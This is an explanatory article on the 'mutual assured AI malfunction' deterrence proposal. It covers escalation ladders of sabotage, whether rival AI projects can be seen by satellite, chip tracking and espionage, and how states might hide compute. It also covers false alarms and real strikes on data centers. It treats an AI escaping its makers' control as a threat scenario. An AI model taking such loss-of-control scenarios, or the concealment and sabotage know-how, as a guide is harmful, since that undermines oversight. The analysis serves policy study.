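# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: what deterrence by sabotage assumes about visibility, vulnerability, takeoff speed and leads

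## The proposal and the four conditions it rests on

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence among states competing in artificial intelligence. A state that tried to gain lasting dominance by building far stronger AI than anyone else could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would have reason not to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

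Mutual Assured AI Malfunction comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published in March and revised in April. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Deterrence is one of three policies in the paper. The others are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI and the chips behind it from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which includes chip manufacturing and military use of AI.

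In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), an interview recorded later that March, Hendrycks explained the timing of the proposal. He said that AI models built for reasoning were improving quickly and that the contest between the United States and China had tightened, so neither country could count on a substantial lead. He contrasted MAIM with an earlier proposal for an American "Manhattan Project", in which the United States would build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. He said such a project would be extremely escalatory and impossible to keep secret.

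### From a rival's superintelligence to a threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such an AI would be much more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term that often means AI able to do the intellectual work of a typical person. The difference matters to the argument because an AI that outclassed every human expert would also outclass them at weapons research. Hendrycks's examples in the interview were a working defense against ballistic missiles and a way to make the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines. Either could take away a rival's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack.

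The argument does not depend on any single weapon, however. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on speed. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence would invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. This is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, which Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, define as a position so strong that even nuclear-armed adversaries could not mount significant resistance.

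Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible route to superintelligence is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors. They distinguish it from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. In the interview, Hendrycks said that a leading company might employ about 200 researchers, and that once an AI can do their job well, the company could run 100,000 copies of it, each working at 100 times human speed. Taken at face value, that is the labor of ten million researchers, or 50,000 times the original staff. Progress would speed up by a smaller factor because experiments also need compute (the chips and data centers on which companies train and run AI), but it could still speed up a great deal. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence.

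The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes two possible outcomes when a state is close to building superintelligence. If the state keeps control of the AI, it can undermine its rivals' security. If it loses control, the AI endangers every state, including the builder. Because these are the only two possibilities, a rival can conclude that it is in danger without guessing which will happen.

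Hendrycks and Khoja argue that promises cannot help in the controlled case. American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, because nothing would bind the United States once it had the advantage. For the uncontrolled case, Hendrycks pointed in the interview to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, by his count the three most cited AI researchers. All three think that people might lose control of a recursion.

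A state that expects this will act before the project finishes, since it may be unable to act afterwards. The state considering building superintelligence can foresee the sabotage. It would spend enormous sums on a project that rivals will wreck, and risk a war, so it holds back or looks for a settlement. In the best case, nobody attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an independent treatment of the proposal, contrasts mutual deterrence, under which both states slow down, with ordinary racing, in which a state tries to speed up while slowing its adversary.

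This short version hides a step, which becomes visible in the reconstruction by Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate from December 2025. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the state that might sabotage it, though the roles could be reversed or Russia could stand in for China. The argument then has three premises:

1. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party falls from power or that China ceases to be a great power.
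2. Expecting this, China takes action against American AI projects.
3. Faced with such action, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war.

The last premise is that sabotage produces restraint. A state whose project is attacked might instead repair the damage and carry on, or strike back.

### A lead in months and a gap in capability

Much of the dispute over MAIM turns on how far ahead the leading state is, and people measure this in two ways. The lead is the number of months the follower needs, at its present pace, to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much stronger the leader's AI is than the follower's at a given moment. By these definitions

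capability gap = lead × the follower's present pace.

The lead in months can stay the same while the gap in capability grows. In an invented example, both countries improve by one unit of capability a month, and the leader is six units, or six months, ahead. The leader then begins a recursion and improves by ten units a month. Six months later, the follower reaches the level where the recursion began, and the leader is 60 units ahead. If the follower then starts its own recursion at the same pace, it is six months behind, as it was at the start, but the gap is now 60 units instead of six.

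A state's security depends on the gap in capability between its AI and its rivals'. A reader defending the proposal in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article uses this point to answer the objection that superintelligence need not bring domination. If development accelerates, the reader argues, a small lead in time can become a large lead in capability, which is why a recursion is a bid for dominance and other AI development is not. Delaney also judges by the capability gap, arguing that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme, and that China is unlikely to lose its place if its AI always stays nearly as good as American AI.

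### The escalation ladder and two kinds of deterrence

A maiming attack is any act meant to disable or slow a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the options on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. Espionage is at the bottom. It does no damage but tells a state what its rivals are building and where they are vulnerable. Covert sabotage comes next and degrades or delays the work. Overt cyberattacks can disable a data center or the power plant that feeds it. Kinetic attacks destroy facilities. Broader hostilities are at the top and extend beyond AI to other things the rival values.

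In the questions and answers appended to the paper, the authors say they do not recommend that anyone carry out such attacks. *Against racing to AGI* notes that they treat kinetic attack as a last resort. Hendrycks called it "pretty needless" in the interview, since a cyberattack on the power supply could stop a data center. The definition of a maiming attack is also imprecise. The comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article counts the theft of a finished model as a kind of maiming, on the ground that theft, like damage, narrows the capability gap.

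*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critical essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives two reasons for using a ladder of escalating measures to stop a project. Small steps leave the other side a chance to back down. They also let an attacker who does not know how well the milder measures work try them before deciding whether it needs harsher ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add that where talks have failed to establish what a state will tolerate, the state can use a limited act of sabotage early on to tell a rival that the rival has crossed a red line. A red line is a development that a state has said it will answer with sabotage, or that others understand it will.

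The MIRI essay also brings in a distinction from the general theory of deterrence. Deterrence by denial dissuades a state from an act by making the act likely to fail; arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion is the standard example. Deterrence by punishment threatens costs beyond the failure of the act, so that even success would leave the state worse off, as when governments threaten sanctions in answer to aggression. An inequality shows where each kind applies. Let V be the value a state places on winning a decisive strategic advantage, C the cost of the project, s the probability that sabotage defeats it, and P the further punishment the state expects. Trying is worthwhile only if

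(1 − s) × V > C + P.

Denial raises s and punishment raises P. The larger the prize, the closer s must come to certainty before denial is enough by itself.

On the ladder, everything from covert sabotage to strikes on data centers is denial, because it targets the project, while broader hostilities are punishment. MIRI's essay notes that this boundary matters, since students of deterrence often regard credible denial as more stable and less escalatory than punishment. The paper proposes that states build data centers away from cities, so that an attack on AI does not also cut off power to a population. This helps keep denial separate from punishment. Hendrycks compared the proposal with the nuclear practice of aiming at military bases instead of cities.

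### How the proposal differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks told his interviewer that he chose the acronym MAIM largely as an allusion to MAD, mutual assured destruction. The two mechanisms are quite different, but he meant to carry over the idea of shared vulnerability, which he also sees in power grids and financial systems. China could take down an American power grid, for example, but the United States could probably do the same in return, and neither country does so.

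| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that rivals see as an imminent threat |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What makes the threat work | Nuclear forces that survive a first strike | AI projects that rivals can see and disable |
| Whether it depends on knowing who attacked | Yes, or the victim cannot strike back at the right country | No, since a wrecked project has failed whoever wrecked it |
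| How long it has to work | It has lasted for decades | Some years, until states agree on something more verifiable |

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which they say works because of seven features: a clear red line, visible attacks, attackers the victim can identify, forces that survive a first strike, a counterstrike that gets through, weapons that do not escape their owner's control, and a shared understanding of all this. They think MAIM lacks four of these and may lack the other three.

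Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the test wrongly applies the standards of retaliation to a scheme of preemption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear program. A state that sabotages a rival's project is not responding to an attack, so it doesn't need reserve forces that could survive one. It also doesn't have to reveal itself, because a government deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on a project cares how likely it is to lose the money, and that likelihood is the same whether or not it could later identify the saboteur.

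The reply resolves only part of the list. A preemptive threat still depends on a red line that both sides understand, on seeing what the rival is doing, and on attacks that succeed. Anonymity also has limits, because the paper presents the threat of maiming as leverage for demanding inspections, and a state can hardly use a threat as leverage without letting the other side know who is making it.

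The authors did not always distinguish preemption from retaliation in their wording. In a TIME op-ed published the week of the paper's release, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that a rival's destabilizing project must "provoke retaliation", and the paper's conclusion mentions a retaliatory response. But they also described the threat in the op-ed as "preemptive sabotage", and the mechanism is the same as in the September reply, with rivals stopping the project before it succeeds.

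### A forecast and a recommendation

The proposal combines a descriptive claim with a normative one. The descriptive claim is that states will threaten and, if necessary, sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence, and that this will hold them back. The normative claim is that states should preserve this situation and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim the paper was defending, and the comment beneath their article concedes that the paper could have been clearer. In a later review, Delaney finds both claims in the paper.

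The descriptive claim comes in stronger and weaker forms. The paper makes it in the present tense, in a section headed "MAIM Is the Default". The TIME op-ed predicts that MAIM will become the default as governments recognize the possibility. Hendrycks was more cautious in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, saying that he was describing where the world might be later, not suggesting that China was already discussing anything of the sort. These forms are compatible if "default" means the situation that tends to arise once leaders take superintelligence seriously. On that reading, the absence of open threats in 2025 does not refute the claim, but states' behavior at the time cannot support it either.

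Delaney estimated a probability of about 70 percent that China expects disempowerment, 60 percent that it would then act effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 percent that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three premises hold. These are one analyst's personal estimates, and multiplying them treats the premises as largely independent, although Delaney also points out that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate.

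The normative claim assumes that sabotage will happen anyway. If so, the choice is between what Hendrycks and Khoja call "unstructured preemption", in which frightened governments strike on poor information, and a regime with understood limits. They want states to discuss red lines, spell out the escalation ladder, open their projects to some form of inspection and refrain from fortifying them. Delaney describes the aim as having the United States and China raise their AI capabilities together, slowly and safely, with the threat of sabotage in the background.

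Someone can accept the forecast but reject the advice. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, describes a "Threat of Sabotage" world as somewhat likely but not as a clear route to lasting safety, and favors an internationally agreed halt. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could refuse the arrangement by protecting its projects and threatening massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. Someone could also favor the advice but doubt the forecast, since a state might need persuading to threaten anything.

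### The four conditions

The proposal depends on four facts about AI, whether it is read as a forecast or as advice. Its authors did not list them together.

1. Visible progress. A state can tell what its rivals' AI projects are doing and how far they have come, well enough to recognize when one of them crosses a red line.
2. Vulnerable projects. A state can disable a rival's project with enough certainty, and for long enough, to keep the rival from a decisive strategic advantage.
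3. A moderate takeoff. AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence slowly enough for rivals to notice and act, and quickly enough for the leader to pull far ahead.
4. A small present lead that could become a large capability gap. No state is yet so far ahead that the others cannot stop it, but the leader could turn an advantage of months into one that its rivals would find intolerable.

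The requirement that takeoff be slow enough can be put more exactly. Call the time between a rival's recognizable crossing of a red line and its decisive strategic advantage the warning window. The threat works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to disable < warning window.

Visibility shortens the time a state needs to detect a rival's project, and vulnerability shortens the time it needs to sabotage that project. Takeoff speed largely determines how long the window for acting lasts, and the window opens sooner if states draw the red line earlier.

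The paper states some of these conditions explicitly and leaves others implicit. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI projects are vulnerable, and argue that developers cannot readily protect large data centers from a determined state. They are nearly as direct about visibility, which they expect espionage to provide even without a rival's cooperation. Hendrycks said in the interview that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

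On takeoff speed, the paper says explicitly that a recursion could be fast, but only implies that it must also leave time to respond. Hendrycks stated this later in a post that MIRI's essay quotes, writing that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it in that time. Hendrycks and Khoja later gave the range as months to years. The condition on the lead is also only partly stated. The paper says that a lead can grow, and the TIME op-ed describes an "expanding lead" for the first nation to automate AI research. The paper treats the closeness of the present race as a fact about 2025 and does not say that the threat would weaken if one country were already far ahead.

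Only some of the conditions give a state a motive for sabotage. A state has little reason to risk war over a rival's project unless the project could open a large capability gap, and a small lead can open one only if takeoff is fairly fast. Fear of an uncontrolled AI is a separate motive that doesn't depend on a gap. If the AI may escape its makers' control, a country two weeks behind has the same reason to stop the project as a country ten years behind.

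To have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project, a state needs the project to be visible and vulnerable, and takeoff to be slow enough to leave time to act on a warning. The rival's current lead must also be small, because a state with much stronger AI might use it to find intruders, hide its work or repair damage faster than others can inflict it. However, a state that is behind in AI can still threaten sabotage. The op-ed predicts that Vladimir Putin will do so although Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, and Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

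Takeoff therefore has to be neither too fast nor too slow. If it is too fast, as Delaney observes, China may be caught unawares. If it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, and China has nothing to prevent. Delaney places the workable range at months to years, which is also how long Hendrycks and Khoja expect takeoff to last.

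## Whether a rival's progress can be seen

Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites and spies to reveal a rival's AI project. They write that a state needs only one unknown software flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, to spy on most AI companies. A satellite image shows that a company has built an enormous data center, while its researchers' messages might show what they are using it for.

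A state might try to observe five things about a rival, listed here roughly from the easiest to see to the hardest.

| What a state observes | How it can find out | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Satellite images, construction permits, electricity use | Which chips are inside and who uses them |
| Chips | Sales records, smuggling reports, estimates from a building's power | What work the chips do |
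| What the chips are doing | Spies, stolen messages, inspections | How capable the resulting AI is |
| What the models can do | Tests of released models, theft of unreleased ones or of test results | What the rival plans to do with them |
| What the rival intends | Informants and intercepted messages among its leaders | Whether the plans will change |

The decision to sabotage depends mainly on the last three. Two companies could have identical campuses and chips, with one answering customers' questions and the other running thousands of AI researchers that design their own successors. Only the second would be attempting an intelligence recursion, but the two campuses would look the same from above. One of the paper's authors, replying to critics in a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, called a recursion an "application" of AI. A red line against recursion concerns how a rival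 uses its chips, so a state cannot tell by counting chips whether the rival has crossed it.

Buildings and chips still matter. They limit what a project can attempt, and an attacker needs to know where they are.

### Buildings and power

Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of AI data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts identify a data center by looking for cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that they estimate how much power the computers inside can use. Where they can, they check the result against permits and company statements.

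The estimates are accurate enough for many purposes. Epoch calculates that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts (MW) probably has a capacity between about 70 and 140 MW. Some errors are larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

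When Epoch AI's data center database launched in 2025, it tracked 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3, 2026 was 46 percent, with a wide 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage tripled in about a year, so much of the compute missing at launch was probably left out because nobody had looked for it yet. Epoch says sites under 100 MW remain a gap and could add up to a significant amount of compute.

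China is a larger gap. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes this to the limits of open sources. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a September 2026 report by Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their building-by-building count covers more than 1,000 facilities and totals over 24 GW. A private firm with commercial tools could therefore narrow the range a great deal, and a government with its own satellites and spies should be able to do better.

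Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China, shows how much outsiders can learn about a single place. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, began with satellite images of its three zones. They set aside the northern zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In the other two they found four buildings with dense cooling and estimated that these could supply 286 MW to computers. To tell whether the buildings were running, they looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for the colored "ghosts" that turning fans leave in an image. They concluded that three of the four were running.

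They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They were fairly confident that the site existed and was operating, but knew its capacity only to within about a factor of two. They had to rely on Huawei's own documents, which describe servers designed for training and running large models, to infer what the chips were doing.

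### Chips and their owners

A state that cannot find every building that holds AI chips can try counting the chips instead, because only a few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce international AI agreements, uses Epoch's figures to make this count worldwide. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, or 5 percent of the total.

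Two analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's compute, one from supply and the other from demand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented capacity and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The next day, ChinaTalk published the second analyst's estimate of how much compute Chinese companies would need for the work they do, which was 2.8 million. The close match is weak confirmation, since the second analyst already knew the first result and admits to a good deal of guessing.

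Ownership also doesn't show who is using a chip. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity and rents nearly all of it. They expect Chinese companies to lease almost 4 GW of capacity abroad by 2029, not counting the hundreds of thousands of chips those companies rent from Western cloud providers. An American analyst could find one of these data centers, identify its Western owner and still not know that a Chinese company was training a model there.

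### How much compute a state could hide

Whether a satellite can find a data center depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10 MW, enough to power 10,000 H100s. A data center of that size fits into a fairly small building but needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. The evidence for the limit is thin because it comes from one computer program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

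Scher and colleagues put the limit in about the same place in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They judge that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000.

These estimates mostly assume that the owner is not trying to hide. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult. The million unaccounted chips set a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster, but to get near it a state would have to collect most of them in one place unnoticed.

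A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest AI data center in the world. Colossus 2 has more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. If a state needs the most compute to reach superintelligence first, it could not do so with a secret cluster of 100,000.

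Better algorithms weaken this reassurance. In a report on protecting such algorithms from theft, the research organization RAND notes that the compute language models need to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in a little over two years, which is around the scale that satellites start to miss. Meanwhile, Epoch AI finds that the compute at the largest open site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A race to stay at the frontier would therefore remain visible, but a state may be able to hide a recursion that needs only a fixed amount of compute.

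A state could also divide the work among many sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart argue that a country that already had the chips could probably hide each of several 5,000-chip clusters and link them for training. They conclude that inspectors should track chips from the factory onward instead of looking for data centers. But matching Colossus 2 this way would take well over 200 such clusters, and each would need deliveries, staff and a network connection that someone might notice.

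Companies already train models across several sites for reasons unrelated to secrecy. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model trained across many sites and xAI's Grok 3 as one trained at a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that it is technically feasible for a company to spread a 10 GW training run over 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The sites would average more than 400 MW, so a satellite would find them all, but an observer might not realize that they were training the same model.

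Training over the ordinary internet would be harder to spot, because thousands of small contributors could take part. Researchers have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, which is small by current standards. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such training is growing about twentyfold a year but is unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that outsiders could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs within ten years if these methods keep scaling. Both could be right, since the second forecast looks further ahead. Those who proposed deterrence by sabotage hope it will be needed only for some years, so the nearer forecast matters more to them.

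### What the chips are doing and what the models can do

Public evidence is much thinner from here on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute five leading American developers use, but each estimate combines research, training and the running of finished models. A state looking for an intelligence recursion would need to separate these uses, and even that might not be enough, because an AI doing research is a running model, just like a chatbot answering customers. The two may look alike even to someone who can measure a building's electricity use. A company could also switch chips from one to the other without changing anything outside the building.

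How visible a rival's progress is also depends on the method of development. A very large training run on a new model would keep a big data center busy for a long time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that a dangerous ability could instead come from a small amount of further training on an existing model, which would give other countries little early warning.

Anyone can test a model once a company releases it, and Chinese companies often publish theirs for anyone to download. Before release, outsiders depend on the developer for anything they learn. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so most outsiders first saw what it could do about seven months later. The delay varies by model, and one case from 2022 is a poor guide to delays today. A company during a recursion would have good reason not to release its best models at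 all, since it could use them for research. If the recursion took only months, a seven-month delay could use up all the warning time.

The best-known surprise of this kind came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed well and had cost much less to develop than leading American models. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), Jason Ross Arnold treats the release as evidence that analysts were watching the wrong things. Arnold cites a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said the release had surprised them. The report inferred that American intelligence had not researched deeply enough to give a warning.

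DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. A cluster of that size is well below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable, and the company credited much of its success to better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. Still, the case is limited as evidence about MAIM. DeepSeek was a private company, and if American agencies had done only initial research on it, they may have missed R1 because they were not watching closely enough. They have had strong reason to watch more closely since. On the other hand, DeepSeek announced R1 itself, and a government project to build superintelligence would be less likely to announce its progress.

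Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival might follow a project's progress in the open and still misjudge what the AI could do in war. Test scores in mathematics or programming do not directly measure whether an AI could disable a nuclear force.

### How far espionage reaches

Espionage could fill most of these gaps. Someone reading a company's internal messages might learn which experiments it is running, how its unreleased models perform and what its leaders plan to do next.

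Supporters and critics of MAIM agree that American AI companies are badly protected. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most of them "remarkably lax", and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a finished model if it wanted to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that AI projects fall far short of the security needed to keep out a capable state. These are judgments from 2025 by people outside the intelligence services, and the most relevant evidence is secret. A thief who takes a finished model can find out what it does but may learn little about the project behind it, and would need continuing access to follow a recursion from week to week.

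Chinese AI projects are probably harder to spy on than American ones. Arnold argues that China's leading AI companies have close ties to the government and that the state faces fewer legal limits on watching its own citizens, which helps it catch spies. Mutual deterrence requires each country to see into the other's projects. If only China can do this well, American threats against Chinese projects rest on guesswork.

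Intent, the last item in the table, is the hardest for spies to establish. Company leaders may not have decided what they will do with a more capable AI, and the government might take control of it later. If promises of peaceful use are worthless, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a state can judge a rival only by its capabilities. Those are easier to observe than intent, but if capability alone justifies sabotage, a company that builds very strong AI only to sell it becomes a target too.

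### Arnold's four problems

Arnold finds MAIM compelling as a framework but considers observation its critical weakness. He describes four problems.

1. The usual indicators are poor proxies. Compute, chips and data centers do not by themselves show how close a country is to superintelligence. Arnold wants analysts to track new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, along with talent and energy.
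2. Progress may come in bursts, so a project might go from ordinary research to a breakthrough before its rivals have a clear picture. Takeoff speed determines how serious this is.
3. Development is spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, several more in allied European countries, and others in China, many of them with more than one site. An intelligence service would have to watch them all.
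4. Spying can itself cause conflict. A spy who learns how far a rival has come may also learn how to catch up, and the rival cannot easily tell which of the two the spy was after. A state could also spread false information to make its projects look less advanced than they are.

On the evidence so far, the poor proxies are the most damaging of the four problems, because a red line against recursion depends on how a rival uses its chips, and the proxies do not reliably show that.

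The number of laboratories developing AI makes a rival's progress look harder to monitor than it is. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A bid for dominance that needed a great deal of compute would have to use the chips of a few large owners, so an intelligence service could concentrate on those owners.

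### False alarms and missed bids

A state that watches its rivals can raise a false alarm or miss a real bid for AI dominance. Arnold gives an example of each. In the first, an American analyst sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the second, the United States fails to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model architecture.

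False alarms can outnumber true ones even when intelligence is fairly good. Suppose that 5 percent of suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and that an intelligence service flags 80 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the harmless projects. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, 50 are real bids and 950 are harmless. The service correctly flags 40 of the real bids and misses 10. It also flags 95 harmless projects. The share of alarms that are true is

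40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30 percent.

About seven in ten alarms are false because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones. In practice there would be only a handful of projects to judge, but the same calculation gives the probability that any one alarm is true.

Whether a government should act on such an alarm depends on how it compares the two mistakes. If sabotage always works, acting makes sense when

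(chance the alarm is true) × (harm of a missed bid) > (chance it is false) × (harm of a wrongful attack).

With these numbers, a government would attack if it thought missing a bid was more than about 2.4 times as bad as attacking a harmless project. A government that expects a missed bid to end its independence would put the ratio well above that. It could be acting rationally even if most of its attacks hit harmless projects.

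Suppose the service requires a second source, equally accurate and independent of the first, to confirm each alarm. It would then flag 32 real bids and between nine and ten harmless projects, so about 77 percent of its alarms would be true. But it would miss 18 of the 50 real bids instead of 10, and the second check would take time. Real sources are also seldom independent, since a rival's deception might fool both.

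The escalation ladder partly addresses uncertainty about a rival's progress. A government can respond to a weak alarm with more espionage and save destructive attacks for cases where it is nearly certain. This works only if the warning comes early enough to leave time to gather more evidence.

### Whether every race has the same problem

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold in September 2025. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM, because frightened states might attack on bad information. In their view, MAIM at least offers remedies, such as talks about red lines and inspections.

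The reply is a reasonable defense against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, provided that its forecast is right and states would be inclined to sabotage each other anyway. If they would not, MAIM makes false alarms more dangerous. It gives a government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to superintelligence a ready-made reason to attack, when that government might otherwise have responded by spending more on its own AI.

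The reply gives less support to the claim that the threat will deter anyone. Deterrence requires states to see a rival's progress well enough, whether or not they would see equally badly in some other kind of race. In the invented example, a state that bids for dominance has a one in five chance of escaping notice. Even if sabotage always stopped the bids that were noticed, and leaving aside any further punishment, a bid would be worth trying whenever the prize was worth more than five times the cost of the project. Lasting dominance over every other country would probably be worth more than that to a government willing to seek it.

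False alarms weaken deterrence too. A state has a reason to hold back only if holding back makes an attack less likely. In the example, restraint lowers the chance of an alarm from 80 percent to 10 percent. If the service flagged half of all harmless projects, restraint would lower it only to 50 percent, and a state might decide that it had little to lose by racing.

The proposed remedies rightly aim for better visibility, which would solve both problems, but they were not in place when the proposal appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues call inspection by AI systems "speculative but increasingly plausible" and expect it to help in the far future, when AI development may need less compute or fewer central sites. Until inspections of some kind begin, a state has to rely on satellites, chip counts and whatever its spies can learn. These sources are probably enough to find a large project and know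 where to strike it, but they are much less reliable for judging whether the project is a bid for dominance.

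## Whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it

Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state could sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, and they give four reasons. Data centers are large and exposed. Building them underground would take three to five times as long as building on the surface. Security at AI companies is lax, which helps saboteurs as much as spies. The supply chain for AI chips is fragile because it depends on a few suppliers.

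The argument runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. An attack can hit. A saboteur or a weapon can reach part of the project and damage it.
2. An attack causes delay. The project as a whole loses time, even after its owner has repaired the damage or moved the work elsewhere.
3. An attack prevents success. The project never gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

Deterrence by denial works only if a state expects sabotage to make its project fail, or to delay it so long that it might as well have failed. Showing that data centers are easy to hit is therefore not enough, because a company that loses a building can carry on in another the next day, and a project that loses two years can still succeed.

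### Data centers hit in 2026

In early March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data center sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Amazon, quoted in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), said the strikes weakened the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that in some cases the water used to fight fires did further damage.

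Six months later, Amazon said that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, and that it was still trying to restore two others in the UAE. In Bahrain, it had no way left to recover anything that customers had not moved out in time. The company told Haranas's readers and its customers only that it was replacing equipment and would give an update in the coming months.

Amazon said, however, that most customers in the UAE had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. The drones put buildings out of use for at least half a year, but the company as a whole kept growing. It had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, so the damaged sites were probably a small part of its capacity.

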